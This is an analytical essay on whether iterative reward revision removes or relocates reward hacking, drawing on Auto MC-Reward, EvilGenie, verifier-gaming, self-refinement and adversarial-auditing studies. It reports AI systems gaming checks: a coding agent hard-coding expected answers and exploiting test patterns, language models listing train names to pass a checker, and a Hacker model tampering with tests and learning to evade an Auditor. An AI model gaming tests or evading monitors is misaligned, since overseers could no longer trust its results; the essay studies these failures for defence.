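In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied agents more like the ones in Auto MC-Reward. Their agents had learned through reinforcement learning to play Atari games, control simulated robots and navigate grid worlds. They used six statistical programs, and no language model, to look for different kinds of gaming.

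Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes for comparison. They agreed with 78.4% of the programs' flags, and the programs caught 81.7% of the gaming that the experts found. Some of these episodes may have been easier than usual, because three of the 15 environments were built to provoke gaming.

Two of the programs need to know how well the agent is doing at the real task. One looks for unusual values of

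ratio = training reward ÷ true reward

and the other checks whether the two rewards still rise and fall together over 50 steps. Neither would work in the diamond search as it stands. The success criterion stays at 0 until the agent reaches a diamond, so the ratio would mean dividing by zero, and nothing can correlate with a number that never changes. Someone would have to supply a finer measure of progress, such as the number of new places the agent has reached. That measure would also have to stay out of the training reward, or the agent could learn to game it.

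A third program needs only the agent's actions. It learns from normal episodes how likely each action is after the two before it, then calculates the *perplexity* of a new episode, which is higher when the actions are harder to predict:

perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ P(action, given the previous two))

The program flags an episode if its perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the mean. This might catch an agent doing something strange, but it could miss one that paces, because pacing is repetitive. If the agent walks forward several steps, makes several turns and then walks back, most of its actions are the same as the two before, so its perplexity could be lower than that of an agent exploring properly.

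These results come from the original version of the paper, published in July 2025. Shihab and colleagues revised it in January 2026 under the title *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The revision also covers language models and introduces a method called the Evaluator Stress Test.

### From contest programs to Minecraft

The most useful lesson from *EvilGenie* for Minecraft is to review both successful and failed attempts. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones, by relying on patterns in the test cases instead of solving the problem. In other runs, it hard-coded some of the expected answers and still failed the visible tests. Auto MC-Reward's Analyzer looks only at failures, so it could miss gaming that succeeds. Adding some successful attempts would be a small change.

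The prompt would also be easy to change. The judges in *EvilGenie* received a list of common ways to cheat and had to give evidence for their verdict. The Analyzer could similarly be asked to look for movement that leads nowhere or a camera that never points ahead.

The Analyzer would still have a harder job than a judge that reads code. When a coding agent writes the expected answers into its solution, the judge can see them in the file. A Minecraft agent's policy is a neural network that nobody can read that way, so the Analyzer has to infer an exploit such as pacing from what the agent does over time, since a single step wouldn't reveal it.

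The judges also had the coding agents' goal, which was to pass the tests. The Analyzer has the agent's goal of finding diamonds but no information about what the code rewards along the way. To give it the same advantage, the system would have to send it the reward code or at least fill in the reward lists.

Gabor and colleagues mention that OpenAI has also used language models to check coding agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This reasoning may include a plan to get around a test. The Minecraft agent outputs only actions, so there is no reasoning to check.

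False alarms would also matter more in Auto MC-Reward than in *EvilGenie*, where a person looked at each flagged solution and could dismiss it. The Analyzer's advice goes straight to the Designer. If the Analyzer wrongly reported that an agent digging for 32 steps was stuck, the Designer might add a penalty for standing still, and the next agent would learn not to dig.

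## Does repeated revision remove specification gaming or move it?

Over three rounds of the diamond search, agents first paced in a tunnel, then died in lava, then looked at the ceiling, and finally turned aside and kept digging. The revisions may have fixed the faults one by one, or they may have kept replacing one fault with another until the loop happened to stop at a behavior that worked.

The argument that revision only relocates gaming has three premises:

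1. The reviewer sees only a sample of the agent's behaviour.
2. The repair penalizes what the reviewer saw and leaves the underlying fault in the code.
3. Training then finds other behaviour that earns reward under the repaired code.

One argument for expecting revision to remove gaming is that a real training run will reach only a few loopholes, and that the environment's success criterion, which the language model didn't write, should expose a bad repair. If so, a series of repairs can end in the intended behaviour.

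Both sides can be right about individual repairs. Suppose agents start with n exploits, and each repair closes one but makes m new ones rewarding on average. The expected number of repairs is then

n + nm + nm² + … = n ÷ (1 − m)

as long as m is less than 1. With four exploits at the start, the loop needs about 8 repairs if m is 0.5 and about 40 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Some relocation is therefore compatible with eventual success, and the real disagreement is about the size of m.

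Li and colleagues describe three revisions, one of which led to a new form of gaming. That would put m at about a third, but with so few revisions, it could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to about 1.9. They also present the sequence as an example of how the system works, so they may have chosen it because it ended well.

### How much does the reviewer miss?

The Trajectory Analyzer reads the last 1.6 seconds of up to ten failed attempts. If an exploit shows up in 5% of such records, there is about a 60% chance that it appears in none of the ten. If it shows up in half, that chance falls to about one in a thousand. Training makes an exploit that earns a lot of reward more frequent, so the Analyzer becomes more likely to see it. But more records of the same length won't help if an exploit takes longer than 1.6 seconds to recognise.

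The behavior a reviewer sees also depends on where the agent starts the test. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program chose test environments for a simulated designer of rewards for a self-driving car. This led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. One of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed. Similarly, in Minecraft, one pool of lava behind the agent might reveal more about the lava penalty than a cave full of lava.

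Reviewers who watch videos can fail in a different way, by scoring outcomes they cannot see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a model writes and revises rewards, though Auto MC-Reward is not among them. During that work, a model scored videos of robots even though the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered the problem only when they looked at the clips themselves.

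People also found some tasks hard to judge. Two of the researchers watched trained robots and rated how fully the robots completed each task. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on patient-care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid-robot tasks. The researchers point out that viewers can't see how hard a robot presses on someone's arm and can't easily judge the speed of an awkward walk.

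Auto MC-Reward's written records avoid some of these difficulties because they include exact positions and angles. The sample is small, but it would be easy to provide a longer and more varied one.

### Does a repair treat the cause or the symptom?

The fix for pacing addressed the cause by replacing the reward for moving with a reward for reaching new places. The lava penalty and the limit on looking up and down both penalized something the Analyzer could detect in the records.

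Penalizing a symptom can still work. After the lava penalty, the agent's next easiest response was to look at the ceiling, which wasn't useful. After the limit on looking up, the next easiest way to avoid the lava penalty was to turn aside, which happened to be useful. Both results depended on which other behaviours were available, not on how well the Designer understood the fault.

Later revisions may also change less than earlier ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

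Auto MC-Reward's sign rule makes most adjustments of that kind pointless. To change what agents learn, the Designer usually has to add, delete or rewrite a condition. These edits give it a better chance of removing a fault completely, but also more opportunities to create one. It can also undo its own earlier work, as it may have done with the reward for reaching new places.

### Repeated repair that worked

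Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, provide the best evidence that repeated repair can succeed. They used four simulated tasks in which agents were already known to game the reward:

| Task | How the agent gamed the reward |
|---|---|
| Managing a pandemic | It kept strict lockdowns in place when few people were infected |
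| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | It cut the cost of treatment at the expense of the patient's health |
| Driving a fleet of cars on a motorway | It blocked the on-ramp, which kept the average speed high |
| Watering tomatoes | It went to a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered |

Their method keeps the original reward and adds a correction to it:

repaired reward = original reward + correction

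A neural network computes the correction for each step. In every round, the method trains an agent on the repaired reward. A judge compares the agent's attempts with those of a *reference policy*, a second agent that may perform quite poorly. The network then learns a correction that fits all the comparisons made so far.

Comparisons alone don't determine how to repair the reward. If the reward ranks a bad attempt above a good one, the network could correct this by lowering the reward for the bad one or raising it for the good one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favor lowering the reward for the bad attempt, and they discourage changes to the reward for attempts that the original reward ranked correctly.

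In all four tasks, this method matched or beat every alternative tested, and its final agents did better than the reference policy. Several other methods also learned from comparisons, but their agents' performance fluctuated or got worse as the methods received more comparisons.

When the researchers removed the two restrictions on the correction, performance became less stable in every task. The repaired reward overvalued poor actions taken by the reference policy. The repair had moved the problem, which a more careful repair largely prevented.

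In these experiments, a program judged attempts by comparing them using the true reward, with some random error. Few real projects could match this judge, because nobody has a formula for the true reward in most tasks that need repair. Each result was also an average of only three training runs.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues continued to train agents on the finished rewards, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. Stopping training early can therefore make a reward seem fully repaired when it isn't.

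The method would suit Minecraft in one respect, because Auto MC-Reward already has a reference policy, the imitation policy from which each round starts. But the Analyzer never compares the trained agent's attempts with those of the imitation policy. Such a comparison might have shown that an agent looked at the ceiling far more often after training than before.

### What does the theory rule out?

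Skalse and colleagues give an exact definition of a reward that agents can game. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions, such as the training reward and the true reward. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching policies can improve one return while making the other worse. If no switch between policies in the set does this, the pair is unhackable.

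This standard is very strict. In the invented example below, both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. The fourth policy is randomized at the start of each episode, behaving like the best policy 35% of the time and like the worst policy otherwise.

| Policy | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 2 | 5 |
| Best | 10 | 10 |
| Mixture of best and worst | 3.5 | 3.5 |

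Switching from the middling policy to the mixture would raise an agent's training reward from 2 to 3.5 but lower its true reward from 5 to 3.5. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, even though the training reward ranks the three original policies correctly.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes every sufficiently small variation on at least one of its policies. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The paper's abstract omits the case of identical rankings, but this makes little practical difference, because reward code that ranked every possible policy correctly would already be as good as the true reward.

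The theorem still applies when considering only policies that earn close to the maximum reward, or only those that almost always choose the same action in a given situation, because both sets have volume. The set of all policies that stay reasonably close to an imitation policy usually has volume too, so the theorem also applies with Auto MC-Reward's penalty for drifting from the recorded play.

The theorem does have limits:

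- It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current ones. Auto MC-Reward's code can use every position the agent has occupied.
- A single pair of wrongly ranked policies makes a reward hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy.
- The definition treats both directions alike. A brilliant policy that earns little training reward counts against the reward, though an agent is unlikely to come across it.

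Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. They cite earlier experiments in which agents gamed five of nine rewards that researchers had deliberately made faulty.

The theorem therefore rules out a perfect final draft in most cases, but it does not constrain m. Every draft could be hackable while the number of exploits that agents find falls to zero.

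Repeated revision looks better under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which counts reward hacking only when an agent does worse than a base policy on the true reward. With the imitation policy as the base, the agent trained on the Designer's unreviewed code would count as hacking if its drop from 38.9% to 35.1% wasn't due to chance. The agent from the full system, at 45.2%, would not, even if it still sometimes used a loophole.

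### How many loopholes can training reach?

Auto MC-Reward's agents train for only 256,000 frames and start from a policy that already digs and walks sensibly, so they may find only the simplest exploits, such as pacing or tilting the head. This supports the view that repeated revision removes specification gaming rather than moving it, at least for agents trained this way.

One result from robotics also suggests that gaming isn't always the main problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 changes to existing systems, and only four clearly helped. One of the four was to keep the version of each agent that earned the most reward during training, which improved benchmark scores. If the agents had mainly been gaming their rewards, this should have selected the versions that gamed them most.

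However, stronger systems find more ways to game a specification. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that would explain which ones went east, such as that eastbound trains have a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and a simple checker accepted the list because it gave the right answer for every train.

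GPT-5-mini never used this shortcut at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high effort. Across all the models, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the problems and 40 from the easier half. A later, more capable agent may still be able to exploit loopholes that a weaker one couldn't reach.

Repairs tested on one agent may also fail simply because they overfit to that agent's training set-up. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this problem, which they call *reward overfitting*. A reward is overfitted when it works well with the training set-up used to develop it but worse than some alternative across a wider range of set-ups. They tested for this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it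 could eat only when it wasn't thirsty.

A reward function in this world has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such functions and ranked them by how well the trained agents did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the learning algorithm, the new ranking often had almost nothing in common with the old one.

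They then asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to train the best agent they could in the same world. The experts chose the algorithm and its settings and wrote the reward by trial and error. Of the experts, 68% overfitted their reward. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward differed significantly from what the expert wanted.

Half of the experts wrote a faulty reward, even though they had only four numbers to choose and knew that the researchers would judge their agents on the real task. An agent can still do well on that task if training never reaches the policy that maximizes the faulty reward, so the fault may go unnoticed until someone trains the agent for longer or uses a better algorithm.

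Booth and colleagues trace some of these mistakes to a misunderstanding of reward. Experts tended to use it to rate how good each situation was, but the agent maximises total reward over time. GPT-4's reward for approaching a cow has the same weakness, because an agent can keep earning the part that rewards movement by pacing back and forth.

### What happens when a score picks the winner?

Eureka relies much more than Auto MC-Reward on its success criterion, the fitness function. If one draft in 16 produces an agent that games the fitness function, Eureka will pick that draft and base the next 16 on it. The search can favor exploits of the fitness function in much the same way that training can favor exploits of the reward code.

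Luck also affects which draft is selected. Suppose 16 drafts are equally good, and each produces an agent that succeeds 40% of the time. If every agent gets 50 test attempts, the highest success rate among the 16 will average about 52%. Eureka addresses this in its final results by training new agents on the winning reward, but a lucky draft can still displace a better one during the search.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows that agents can exploit loopholes in the benchmark score itself. It examines 67 agents that reward-writing systems had trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but all nine flailed wildly, and raters judged their movement unnatural.

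The researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand to check whether reinforcement learning caused the problem. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both scored about as well as the trained agents, so the problem was in the benchmark's reward.

In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One agent scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

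The study's two raters were both authors, and it didn't compare weak and strong selection, so it can't show that choosing the highest scorer made the behaviour worse. The authors hypothesise that the gap between scores and natural behaviour will widen as these systems improve.

Auto MC-Reward never discards a draft for scoring badly. This puts less pressure on its success criterion, but it also weakens the claim that the criterion protects the system. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* combines existing parts into a system called ERA-U, which keeps the old reward unless a new one beats it. Auto MC-Reward could do the same and still test only one draft per round.

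The diamond criterion is harder to game than a formula for walking, though it ignores the condition in which the agent arrives.

### When one model writes and another copy judges

GPT-4 wrote, checked and diagnosed the rewards in Auto MC-Reward, so the same error about Minecraft could have affected all three tasks. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar arrangement with essays instead of code.

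The researchers took 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model judged each essay, scoring it from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Both copies had the same scoring guide, and they repeated the process five times. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4.

The judge and the author could each see either one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. Pan and colleagues recruited 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays. Three of them scored each version of an essay, and nobody scored two versions from the same series.

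With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. So the model could judge the essays reasonably well, but something about taking part in the revisions had inflated its scores.

Shared context seems to explain the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. When the author and the judge saw the same number of previous rounds, the scores diverged, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each condition, a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

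The judge's scores and the human scores agreed most on grammar and punctuation, where both rose steadily. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off or fell. Pan and colleagues suspect that the two copies of the model misapplied the scoring guide in the same way, so the judge scored the author's mistakes as improvements.

GPT-4 did better. Its judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. The experiment used the same model for both roles, so it didn't test whether using different models would help.

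No training took place in this experiment, and reward code is easier to check than an essay because a program either runs or crashes. Choosing what to reward would be a closer match to judging an essay, because opinions about good Minecraft play matter as much as opinions about good writing. The Reward Critic reads the Designer's comments along with the code, so it starts from the Designer's interpretation of the task. It approved a lava penalty described in a comment as applying "close to lava", even though the code ignored distance.

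The Analyzer sees neither the code nor its comments. This makes gaming harder to recognise, but on Pan and colleagues' evidence, it may also keep the Analyzer from adopting the Designer's mistakes. A fresh copy of the model, given the agent's trajectories and the code without comments, could recognise gaming more easily without adopting those mistakes.

### Would a hidden test help?

Helff and colleagues exposed the shortcut in their train problems by renaming all the trains and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still worked, but a list of train names failed.

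They then trained two identical language models, one with the simple checker and one with the checker that renamed the trains. With the simple checker, the model began using the shortcut partway through training and used it more and more. With the stricter checker, the gap between the two tests stayed near zero.

This is strong evidence that a better test can remove a known exploit. It is weaker evidence that the gaming didn't move elsewhere, because the researchers measured gaming as the gap between these two tests and would have missed a new shortcut that passed both. The experiment also covers only one kind of puzzle.

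A comparable test in Minecraft could use the simulator's record of where lava is, including lava the agent can't see. An agent that looked at the ceiling would avoid the training penalty, but the test would still count its time next to lava. If the Designer received this measure and wrote it into the reward, agents could game it too, so at least one measure would have to stay hidden from the Designer.

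Human feedback is another independent check. People spotted the bad camera angles and the flailing robots in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The two raters agreed more on whether a robot had completed its task (correlation 0.83) than on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). In Minecraft, people could probably recognise an agent that stares at the ceiling, but they may disagree about whether an agent is exploring a cave sensibly.

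### Searching for exploits before agents find them

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to find exploits and another to detect them. They work with language models that learn from a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model called the Hacker learns to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. A small network called the Auditor examines the reward model's internal activity and learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Hacker earns more if it avoids detection, so both keep improving. In the second stage, the researchers train an ordinary language model and reduce its reward whenever the Auditor suspects an exploit:

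adjusted reward = reward × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

Here γ isn't a discount factor. It sets how severely the Auditor's suspicion reduces the reward.

In one test, models had to write programs that passed a set of tests. They could cheat by writing the expected outputs into the program or by tampering with the tests. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models in the study:

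| Training | Gaming rate | Problems solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on known exploits, which is similar to a repair, removed less than half of the gaming. The Auditor removed about two-thirds without reducing the number of problems solved, but the gaming rate was still almost five times the rate before reinforcement learning. GPT-4 classified which programs counted as gaming, so the rates depend on its classifications.

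Beigi and colleagues found that gaming could spread from one task to another. A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming problems also became 22.5% more likely to agree with users who were wrong, although it got no reward for agreeing. This tendency grew faster once its cheating had levelled off.

Reward code has no internal activity for an Auditor to examine, so the full method wouldn't work in Auto MC-Reward, but the Hacker would be easier to adapt. In each round, researchers could train a second agent that keeps its training reward only if it fails to find a diamond. If this agent earned more than agents that succeed, the code would have a loophole, and the agent's trajectories would show it.

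The search would add one training run of 256,000 frames to each round. It could find exploits that no earlier agent had tried, unlike CARD's check on revised code, which reuses old attempts. It would still miss exploits that were too hard for the second agent to find.

### An experiment to settle the question in Minecraft

None of these studies counts how many exploits appear and disappear in each round of revision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest by tracking how well agents do after each repair, but they don't count the ways the agents game the reward.

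Researchers could do this with the diamond search:

1. Before starting, they choose several measures that the language model will never see, such as time spent near lava and the number of different places visited, rounded to the nearest metre.
2. They run the revision loop 20 times, for ten rounds each. In 20 further runs, the Designer revises the code without any information about the agents' behaviour.
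3. After each round, they test the agent 30 times and save the complete trajectories.
4. Two people who don't know which round a trajectory comes from sort any suspicious behaviour into types.
5. For each type, the researchers remove the part of the reward that seems to encourage it and train again. If the behaviour stops, they count it as an exploit.

Retraining is necessary because an agent can behave strangely without gaming its reward, as the sparse-reward agent did when it got stuck looking up. The runs with uninformed revisions would show how often exploits appear or disappear just because the code changed.

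Thirty attempts would give a 96% chance of seeing an exploit at least once if it occurs in 10% of attempts. The 20 ordinary runs would include 180 revisions. If half of those were repairs and the true value of m were 0.5, the estimate's margin of error would be about ±0.15, small enough to distinguish it from 1.

Testing would use most of the frames. Training all 400 agents would take about 100 million frames, while testing them could take up to 720 million. The total is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train its VPT agent to make a diamond pickaxe, not counting the extra training in the last step.

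If revision removes gaming, the number of exploits should fall from round to round, and the success rate should rise. If it only moves gaming, the types of exploits should change while the number stays about the same. The exploits might also disappear from the 32-step records that the Analyzer reads while the hidden measures show no improvement. In that case, the repairs would have taught agents to game the reward in ways the Analyzer can't detect.
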